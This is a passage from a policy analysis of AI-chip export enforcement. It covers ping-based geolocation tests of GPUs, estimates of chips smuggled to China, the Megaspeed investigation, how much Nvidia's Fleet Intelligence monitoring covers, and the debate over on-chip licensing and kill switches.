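Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested a fingerprint of this kind, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. The pattern barely changed across 358 snapshots of one Nvidia RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours. It also distinguished that chip without error from an RTX PRO 6000, a different model. But an operator hiding a diverted chip would more likely substitute another of the same model, and for that case Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

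### Where the servers stand and how the cables run

A landmark is most useful close to the chip, because a distant one produces a circle too large to exclude much. More landmarks help when their circles overlap in a small area. In the earlier example, the chip was within 1,000 km of Singapore. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur got a reply after 2 ms of travel, the chip would also be within 200 km of that city. This would exclude Singapore and Jakarta, but not the nearest part of Sumatra.

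Near a border, the landmark's direction from the chip also matters. The data centre 150 km from the border could instead have a landmark 50 km away. If the landmark is on the side away from the border, it is 200 km from the border, so the round trip can take up to 2 ms. The signal needs 0.5 ms of that, which leaves 1.5 ms for other delays. If the landmark is on the border side, it is only 100 km from the border, so the limit drops to 1 ms and leaves 0.5 ms for other delays.

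Brass and Aarne thought a few landmarks each would probably be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from most restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, a single landmark might cover only one large city or subregion.

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne describe a packet sent from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm and Munich, travelling about 11,050 km when the direct distance is 7,500 km. The IAPS document notes that internet providers in countries with less developed networks may send even domestic traffic through another country. It recommends putting landmarks in data centres with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers. The owners also have to cooperate, because a normal firewall would block the landmark's messages.

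Congestion varies, so each landmark should send several challenges, typically 20 according to the document, and keep only the fastest reply. This is safe because congestion can only add to the travel time.

With enough landmarks, the results on ordinary networks are good. The IAPS document cites accuracy within 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500 machines, and similar results in the United States with 450. Brass and Aarne cite a method with a median error below 10 km when landmarks were plentiful and well placed. These tests used ordinary internet computers, and most had no operator trying to deceive the system. For sites near a border, the IAPS document suggests more landmarks or an antenna for authenticated satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system.

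The landmarks' own positions must also be correct. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* examined a public network of measuring devices, called probes, whose hosts report the devices' positions. It looked for reported positions that were physically impossible given the probe's delays to the internet's root name servers. An adversary could do more damage by taking over landmarks. Brass and Aarne cite an experiment in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted an estimated location by about 700 km. ASF and GeoComply propose that the landmarks regularly time signals to one another, so that one reporting false delays would stand out.

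### Tests and products in 2025 and 2026

Alpay and Alpay ran the most detailed field tests, using RIPE Atlas probes and similar servers to locate GPUs they had rented. Transformer also mentions a demonstration on Nvidia's H100, as do Avellar and Grunewald.

| Test | What the test timed | Landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented GPU server in Bulgaria | Signals from the server to known machines | 30 of 48 replied | Within 3,168 km of one landmark; excluded 9 of 11 candidate cities |
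| Nvidia V100 | Signals between probes and the server | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site; excluded all 11 false locations |
| Nvidia B200 | Signals from probes to an open port on the server | 169, of which 168 were usable | Within 44 km of the declared site; excluded all 11 false locations |
| Nvidia H100 demonstration | Chip's reply to a landmark | Servers rented from Google Cloud | Worked as a basic prototype; no published error |

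The first three results show how much the location estimate depends on the nearest landmark. For the B200, the closest probe measured a round trip of 0.79 ms, which limits the chip's distance from it to 79 km, with no time subtracted for processing. The closest usable landmark for the V100 gave a limit of 298 km. In the Bulgarian test, the measurements could not distinguish Sofia, the declared site, from Reykjavik, so Alpay and Alpay had to use other evidence, such as the name of the internet provider.

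One landmark in the B200 test also had a badly recorded location. Its probe measured a round trip of less than a millisecond, but its registered location was too far away for that to be possible. The probe was excluded from the analysis because its measurement conflicted with all the others.

These numbers are encouraging but need careful interpretation. The 44 km is the distance from the site the provider declared, and nobody visited to confirm the machine was there. In the Bulgarian test, most false locations were on other continents, and excluding Sydney or Buenos Aires is much easier than excluding a town 150 km away across a border. The servers' operators also had no particular reason to interfere.

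The B200 test timed a reply from the server's network port, not one that the chip had signed. Alpay and Alpay argue that their fingerprint solves this problem by tying the timing to a particular chip. They store the fingerprint and the delays in the same certificate but collected the two separately, so a relay could in principle have answered the probes from the declared site while the GPU ran the fingerprint test somewhere else.

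The H100 demonstration used the approach that matters for enforcement, in which the chip proves its identity in reply to a landmark. Transformer reports only that the demonstration succeeded, and Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary, but neither source gives the number of chips, the distances or the error. There appears to be no public test that times signed replies from AI chips at known sites and reports the error in the estimated locations.

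Commercial products have not filled this gap. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported on 1 December that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delay as well as telemetry to estimate where chips are. The article gave no error figure, and Nvidia's manuals describe no such check. GeoComply says its existing location technology is on more than 200 million devices, but phones and laptops can use signals unavailable to a chip in a data centre. GeoComply's paper with ASF describes a design for AI chips but includes no test results.

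In the absence of better trials, CSET compared methods by simulation. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Of five categories of method, only physical inspection and ping timing met CSET's requirements of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET then modelled the cost and the number of diverted chips found in more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. A simulation can test this conclusion under many assumptions, but it cannot replace the missing measurements of how signed replies behave in real data centres.

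Cost estimates have risen since the first proposal but remain small for a company of Nvidia's size. Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware alone at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark figure matches an estimate reported by Transformer of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. Renting capacity from cloud companies, as the H100 demonstration did, might be cheaper.

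Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to supply the firmware and run the landmarks, and BIS to periodically ask exporters or users to start a check. They think this could be in place in about a year. Nvidia's current chips already have the keys and can sign a nonce, so the remaining work is mainly to connect signing to the landmarks and make its timing predictable.

A test now in preparation could provide better evidence. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100s each, running real workloads at a government-funded research institute. The institute will direct an independent team that tries to defeat the system, and Lucid will not see the test plan in advance. One goal is to detect when someone moves a GPU without permission. Lucid has no results yet but has promised to publish them even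 if the system fails. It acknowledges that 16 GPUs are far fewer than a frontier cluster has.

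## Can a tool that customers enrol in reveal smuggled chips?

An optional tool can reveal very little about smuggling, because smugglers have no reason to enrol. A requirement is more useful because once every chip in a group is supposed to report, investigators have a reason to look for one that stops reporting. How strongly this suggests diversion depends mainly on how common diversion is and how often honest customers' servers stop reporting.

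### How much smuggling there is

Every published total of smuggled chips is modelled from known cases. The most recent is from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had moved a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.5. The median would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China.

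Epoch estimated smuggling into China in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave about 700,000.

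The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

Two earlier estimates were lower. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) covered only 2024, and the analyst Aqib Zakaria extended its work to 2025. The table uses Epoch's comparison of all three estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

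| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Zakaria | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker support than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. A mistake in that method could affect all three.

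Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently.

Documented shipments are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records, so its totals are a minimum. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips,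 records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that some universities that bought Nvidia chips were on US blacklists.

### What US prosecutors allege

The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department has accused several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware through another company, which passed servers on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors state explicitly that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch estimates that the whole scheme involved about 80,000 chips, but its model allows for only half of the $2.5 billion having been diverted.

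According to the indictment, the intermediary had nowhere to store or use most of the servers it was buying. Anyone who compared its orders with its floor space and power supply might have noticed the mismatch without any software on the chips.

Other cases are much smaller. In one, a plea deal supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China through a company called Hao Global. Investigators and reporters have also relied on smugglers' messages to each other, as the title *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) suggests.

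### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company, so Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States would cover it. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The remaining 50,000 or so are unaccounted for, but they are not necessarily in China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

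US officials were investigating Megaspeed well before the case became public. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports a joint statement issued by the Commerce and Justice departments in November 2026. According to the statement, Commerce began its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list and federal agents inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement refers to criminal conduct that "may have occurred", so diversion by Megaspeed is still an allegation.

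Nvidia's checks have not settled the matter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises Bloomberg's findings:

- In November 2025, Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found.
- Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.
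- Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. Nvidia says the ban is still in place, and that Commerce has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components.
- Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. It was 50,000 too low.

The faulty count is the most serious of these problems for a monitoring tool. Nvidia can notice that a chip is missing only if it knows the customer had it. Most of its chips reach customers in servers that other companies assemble or sell, so a reliable list also needs accurate records from those companies.

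### Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him over earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion to China. Huang replied that these were not lies and that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

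In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) described Fleet Intelligence as technology to help detect and prevent smuggling. He also said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. The admission is significant because Huang heads the company that provides the tool, but it also suits Nvidia because it spreads the blame for smuggling. Huang gave a further assurance that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, but this covers only what Nvidia believed and does not establish where the chips went.

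Huang said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because its on-site inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes.

### The chips that nobody enrols

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers about 100,000 GPUs, which is about 1 per cent of those it has sold in recent years. Quarterly estimates by Epoch AI add up to about 9.5 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs sold between early 2022 and late October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* checks this against Huang's disclosure that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Fleet Intelligence covers about 1.4 per cent of those 7 million.

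The current share is probably lower, because the 100,000 figure is recent and the 9.5 million figure is a year old. Duprey (2026), in *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing*, reports Epoch's estimate that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. That is about 1.2 million chips if nearly all of them were Blackwells. At that pace, Nvidia's total would have passed 14 million by the end of November 2026, and coverage would be about 0.7 per cent.

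These shares are a somewhat unfair measure of the tool, since most of the world's chips are in places where diversion is less of a concern. Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If Nvidia's chips follow the same pattern, about 1.7 million of the 9.5 million are outside both countries. Even if every enrolled chip were among those 1.7 million, the tool would cover only about 6 per cent of them.

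Which chips are enrolled matters more than how many. Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips is about 5 per cent of the 9.5 million sold. If the 100,000 enrolled chips were a random sample, roughly 5,000 of them would be smuggled. But most of their owners probably chose to enrol, or at least did not mind being monitored, so the real number is likely to be close to zero. Finding no smuggled chips among those enrolled therefore provides almost no evidence about the other 99 per cent.

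Investigators also learn little from a chip not being enrolled while so few customers enrol. Suppose smugglers have diverted 500 of 10,000 chips, and owners enrol 1 per cent of the other 9,500, or 95 chips. The 9,905 unenrolled chips include all 500 diverted ones, so an unenrolled chip has a 5.05 per cent chance of being diverted, compared with 5 per cent for any chip picked at random.

The diverted share of unenrolled chips rises as more honest owners join. If honest owners enrolled 90 per cent of their chips, only 950 of those chips would remain unenrolled, and diverted chips would make up about 34 per cent of the unenrolled total. In principle, an optional tool could reach that level if enrolling made it easier to get supplies, which is why the reseller quoted by Martin was willing to adopt it. Coverage of about 1 per cent suggests this had not happened by the time Nvidia announced its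 requirement.

### When silence becomes evidence

Suppose instead that Nvidia's requirement brings all 10,000 chips into the service, and that a diverted chip stops reporting. Chips that have not been diverted also stop reporting when drivers hang, firewalls change or engineers take servers out for repair. Nvidia has not published a failure rate, so this example uses an illustrative 3 per cent.

| | 500 chips diverted | 50 chips diverted |
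|---|---|---|
| Honest chips | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Honest chips that fall silent (3%) | 285 | about 299 |
| All silent chips | 785 | about 349 |
| Share of silent chips that are diverted | 64% | 14% |

The tool and the failure rate are the same in both cases, but a silent chip is more likely to have been diverted when more chips are diverted overall. With 500 diverted chips, nearly two in three of the silent ones have been diverted, whereas with 50, six in seven are silent for an ordinary reason.

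In the first case, Nvidia or BIS would have good grounds to go straight to site visits and check serial numbers against the sales list. Nvidia could also hold back further shipments until the customer produced the chips. Doing the same in the second case would mostly punish customers with broken software. It would be better to ask for an explanation first and allow about a week for repairs. If nine in ten of the undiverted chips then started reporting again, about 30 would still not be reporting, along with the 50 diverted ones. Diverted chips would then make up 63 per cent of those not reporting, and visits would be as worthwhile as in the first case.

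Nobody knows beforehand which case applies, but the repair period also helps investigators find out. If most of the silent chips start reporting again, faults were probably the main cause. If most stay silent, investigators have more reason to suspect diversion. They can also check whether the silent chips are grouped together. Many Blackwell chips come in racks of 72, so the 50 diverted chips in the example could all be in one rack. Faults are more likely to be scattered, although a power cut or network failure can silence a whole building.

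A single on-site inspection may not reveal smuggling. Epoch cites press reporting that a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, which wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch still lists the order, for 2,400 chips, among its smuggling cases. Checking installation is different from checking who owns the machines, so C4ADS calls for meaningful verification of end users after the sale.

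The calculation also assumes that smuggled chips stop reporting. Some smugglers could try to send false reports, which is easier on older chips that Fleet Intelligence cannot attest. If half of the 500 diverted chips still appeared to report normally, those 250 would go unnoticed, and the diverted share of the silent chips would fall to 47 per cent. Location checks based on signed, timed replies would make false reporting much harder, at least away from borders.

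If a chip is diverted before anyone enrols it, it never starts reporting, so Nvidia would not see it stop. The alleged Supermicro scheme could have worked this way, because the servers went to an intermediary that passed them on. Nvidia could catch such cases by setting a deadline by which each chip sold to a covered customer must start reporting. It has not announced one, and a deadline would depend on the same sales records that reportedly proved inadequate with Megaspeed.

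### Permitted chips and restricted users

Even a perfect location check misses a chip that is where it should be but is being used by someone who should not have access to it. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) described a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. The chips would have passed any location check before, during and after the visit.

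Most customers can rent chips over the internet, so they do not need to travel. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Most of this is chips from Chinese companies and computing rented remotely. Smuggled chips are a smaller part, so a tool that stopped all smuggling would not affect much of China's access to computing.

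Until recently, much of this renting was legal. Epoch noted in April 2026 that US rules generally permitted Chinese customers to use chips abroad, with restrictions on certain uses and users. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, called remote access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand unacceptable (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

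By then, BIS required a licence for data centres that serve companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, or about 760 H100s. It also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after its chips have arrived. The use of a chip can therefore become unlawful even if the chip has not moved, changed owner or missed a report.

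To enforce this rule, BIS needs to know which company rents the chips, who owns it and how much computing it receives. Those facts are in contracts, billing records and company registers. Fleet Intelligence could support an audit if, for example, a cloud company declared that it rented 500 chips to one customer but its telemetry showed 2,000 running at full load. But it could not identify who was using the other 1,500.

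### What partial coverage can still do

Supporters of partial coverage can reply that a tool can be worth having even if it doesn't catch every smuggler, because it can make smuggling more expensive and leave inspectors with fewer places to search.

The tool makes smuggling more expensive, but the increase may be modest. A smuggler who buys through a covered neocloud now has to explain missing chips, fake their reports or find another route. But Epoch notes that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two cases for which it gives both prices, the markup is about $10,000 and $26,000 per chip, which would pay for many shell companies and proxy servers. The risk of losing future supplies or being prosecuted is probably a stronger deterrent than the extra work, but it depends on somebody following up when chips stop reporting.

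Smugglers may also move to buyers outside the requirement, such as the pharmaceutical company in the Russian case. This matters more if those buyers can handle large volumes. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions, which suggests that a few large channels matter most, and a drug company ordering 50,000 accelerators would attract attention. However, large schemes may be overrepresented in the list if they are easier to discover. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising in China, many selling only dozens of chips a month. A requirement for neoclouds might not affect much of this smaller trade.

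The case for using the tool to narrow the search is stronger. In the example with 500 diverted chips, an inspector who picked chips at random would find that one in 20 was diverted. Picking only from the silent chips would raise that to nearly two in three, about 13 times as many for the same effort. With 50 diverted chips, the rate would rise from one in 200 to about one in seven, or 29 times as many. These gains apply only to chips that are supposed to report. For the rest, inspectors still have to rely on trade records, informants and visits. Anyone checking an international agreement would have the same difficulty with undeclared chips.

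## What changes when a control sits in software and not in the chip?

Operators can delete a software control or never install it, so smugglers can leave out an agent such as Fleet Intelligence. Controls built into the chip appeal to people worried about smuggling because operators cannot remove them. But these controls are also slower to introduce and harder to correct, and they can do more damage if the wrong people take charge of them.

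### Software, firmware and silicon compared

The entries on harm for firmware and silicon apply to controls that can stop the chip. A control that only reports can do much less damage, whichever layer it sits in.

| | Host software | Firmware | Silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the operator remove it? | Yes, with a standard command | Only by defeating the chip's security checks | Only by altering the chip itself |
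| Does it work on chips already sold? | Yes | Yes, if the owner installs an update | No |
| Time to deploy | Available now | About a year | About 4 to 8 years |
| Cost | Free to customers | Low for the manufacturer | Little chip area; development cost unknown |
| Correcting mistakes | New version of the program | Signed update, if owners install it | Often needs new chips |
| Harm if abused or compromised | Leaked data, or an attack on the server | Mass shutdown, which an update might reverse | Mass shutdown, possibly permanent |

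Removing the Fleet Intelligence agent takes no special skill. Nvidia's *DEB Installation*, a guide for servers running Ubuntu, includes a section on uninstalling it. Nvidia's command reference also shows how to stop the agent without removing it.

Firmware is harder to alter than other software. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that chips with a feature called Secure Boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. An attacker can sometimes get past Secure Boot by disturbing the chip's power supply exactly when it checks the signature. This takes physical access and skill, and would be difficult to repeat on thousands of chips.

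A control built into the silicon could be harder still to defeat. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) designed the scattered security blocks mentioned earlier so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits next to them. An attacker normally needs to succeed only once, but here would have to succeed thousands of times on each chip. However, Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, so this protection is still only a design.

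Firmware updates can reach chips already sold, but only if their owners cooperate. In his 2024 firmware design, Petrie suggested compelling owners by law or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier export licensing. These measures would do little to make someone who already has smuggled chips replace the old firmware. Firmware therefore has the same enrolment problem as Fleet Intelligence, but it differs once a chip is updated, because rollback protection can stop the chip from going back to an earlier version.

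Estimated deployment times are also shorter for software and firmware. Petrie thought a firmware licensing scheme could have a proof of concept in three months and reach customers within a year. For silicon, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer started in January 2027, the transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because older chips would stay useful for longer.

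Petrie and Aarne also describe a middle option, adding separate hardware to finished servers. One candidate is the network card, which handles traffic between servers and can come from a different manufacturer. Replacing it would require less help from Nvidia than redesigning the GPU. But an attacker could detach it more easily than a circuit inside the chip, so it would probably need a sealed enclosure.

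The cost comparison is the least certain. Fleet Intelligence is free to customers, and the earlier estimate for location-checking firmware was under $1 million. Petrie's hardware security blocks would take up very little of the chip, but design work, testing and any enclosure would add to the cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances and 5 per cent if regulations demanded it. These figures are not estimates of what the hardware would cost.

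Mistakes are easiest to correct in software, where a customer can install a new version and the agent restarts by itself. In firmware, a chip's owner may be able to avoid the fix. Suppose version 5 contains a flaw that version 6 fixes. The owner of a chip that has never been updated past version 4 can still install version 5 and exploit the flaw indefinitely. Petrie's design hardwires the key that the chip uses to check licences into the silicon, which stops anyone from substituting another key but also stops the manufacturer from replacing it if somebody steals the matching private key.

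The possible harm depends on what the control does as well as where it sits. Fleet Intelligence's agent is read-only, so the most obvious danger is that someone leaks where a customer's chips are and how busy they are. But customers install the agent with administrator rights, and a malicious update could do things that its published code does not. A licensing system creates larger risks. Petrie lists three: somebody could destroy every copy of the authorising keys and disable the chips permanently, steal the keys and issue unlimited licences, or cut the network until the licences ran out. His remedies include backup copies of the keys, several key holders and licences that last for days. If the system were in firmware, the manufacturer could also release an update that dropped the licence requirement, which would be impossible if the requirement were built into the silicon.

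### Proposals for controls on the chip

Researchers proposed built-in controls well before Nvidia announced its monitoring software. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommended a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check for up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence, and would stop the chip from working if either was missing.

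CNAS argued that companies already used much of this technology. Apple relies on on-chip security to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Commercial versions were not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS thought leading firms could develop versions that would in 18 months to four years.

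It proposed doing this in stages. Chipmakers would begin with firmware licences on exports to places with a high risk of diversion. They would then make chips tamper-evident, so inspectors could see whether anyone had interfered with them, and eventually tamper-proof, which would reduce the need for inspections.

CNAS also saw a commercial benefit for chipmakers. If a chip could block banned users, the US government would have less reason to restrict sales to whole countries. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to offer firms access to export markets in return for building the security features.

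RAND, another think tank, published a report on hardware controls the same year. According to Ansari, it described a scheme in which a GPU without a valid licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features on processors customers already own. The report also described chips that could exchange data at full speed only within an approved group, to stop buyers from assembling large clusters. Ansari considers that idea speculative, partly because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

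*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed the most developed design. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, observe the data and instructions passing through, and sign statements about the chip's work. For example, it could confirm that a training run had stayed below a set number of operations without revealing the exact number or the model.

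If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its private key and could no longer sign anything. Its owner or a regulator could also choose a version that destroyed the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues kept this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The word "flexible" in the title refers to rules that authorised parties could change later. Those parties might be the chip's owner alone or a group of governments. The device could also require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if it did not receive one. This partly solves the problem of correcting mistakes in hardware, but it makes the chip depend on whoever issues the updates.

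Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work, though they expected early ones to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. That looks optimistic given their own estimate that integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari says nobody has published figures for how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

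Proposals differ on how forceful a control should be. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that location tracking should always be on and that a chip should not function without it, because a mechanism that an operator can disable can't show that a chip is in a permitted place. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes hardware that slows AI workloads by degrees, because a complete shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system.

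### China's inquiry and Nvidia's reply

Fortune (2025) reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip and demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits.

Accounts of the allegation differ in strength. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the regulator asserted that the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability because of tracking and remote-shutdown technologies built into the chip. In the weaker version, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator refers to US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and to American AI experts who described Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies as mature. That description does not establish that the H20 contains them, and the translated statement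 does not mention any test of the chip.

The lawmakers' proposal was a bipartisan bill from May 2025, according to heise's *“Sophisticated” backdoors*. China had thus used a proposal in Congress to add tracking to future chips as part of its case against a chip already on sale. Security may not have been its only motive. Chen notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after the Trump administration approved H20 exports.

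Nvidia denied the allegation the next day, according to *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025). It then issued a longer statement by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025) describes Reber as a former US government cybersecurity official.

Reber's statement, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, was also aimed at Washington. It rejected calls to require kill switches, meaning built-in controls that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge or consent. Reber gave three main reasons:

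- A kill switch would be a single point of failure. Hackers or hostile governments could take it over, and GPUs are used in air-traffic radar and medical scanners as well as AI data centres.
- Customers would lose trust in American technology. Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.
- Transparent software is a better way to manage GPUs, provided that customers use it with their knowledge and consent.

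Reber's example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. It was meant to give users strong encryption while letting the government read their messages using stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and he argued that the government's access had itself undermined confidence in the system.

### How far the single-point argument goes

Reber's objection has some force against Petrie's off-switch because the keys that authorise the chips are held outside them, and one authority could stop every chip by ceasing to issue licences. The circuits don't have a similar weakness, since each chip contains thousands of independent blocks and so has no single point of failure for someone trying to unlock it.

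Dividing the keys among several governments reduces this risk only under some voting rules. Suppose five governments each hold a key. If a licence needs all five signatures, a thief has to steal five keys to issue false licences, but any one government can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If a licence needs only one signature, the chips stop only if all five governments refuse, but a thief needs just one key. If it needs three, a thief has to steal three keys, and the chips stop only if three governments refuse.

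Nvidia's chips already depend on a key that the company uses to sign firmware. Petrie noted in 2024 that anyone with a manufacturer's signing key could make altered firmware look genuine. To misuse the key, they would still have to get that firmware onto customers' chips. A licensing authority could do harm more easily, simply by not issuing licenses.

Past security failures support Reber's general caution. Ansari recounts how researchers repeatedly found ways to attack SGX, a protected processing area in Intel's processors. A governance feature would add complicated code and circuitry for attackers to study. But these failures also count against relying heavily on the attestation in Nvidia's own chips, which belongs to the same family of technology.

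His examples of hospitals and air-traffic control are less persuasive. CNAS aimed its proposal mainly at specialised data-centre chips, and suggested only limited mechanisms for consumer GPUs if the United States restricted their export. It explicitly rejected secret monitoring and insecure back doors. A licence requirement that every buyer knows about is different from a hidden switch, though it could still be dangerous.

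### Reporting is not the same as disabling

Most of Reber's argument concerns chips that somebody else can stop. It applies much less to a chip that only signs a message showing its identity and approximate location. An attacker who extracted one chip's private key could send false reports in that chip's name, but the chip would keep working. If the service receiving the reports failed, a hospital using the chip would not notice.

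The comparison with the Clipper Chip is also weaker here, because Clipper gave the government a way to read private messages, while a timed, signed reply does not expose a customer's data or model. Reporting could still show a foreign government where a country's AI data centres are, and Nvidia or BIS could use the results to cut off further supplies.

Petrie and colleagues argue that a system limited to verification would give governments no new coercive power. That is roughly right for the chip itself, but it understates the practical effect of better information. A government that can see which company moved its chips can use its existing powers much more precisely.

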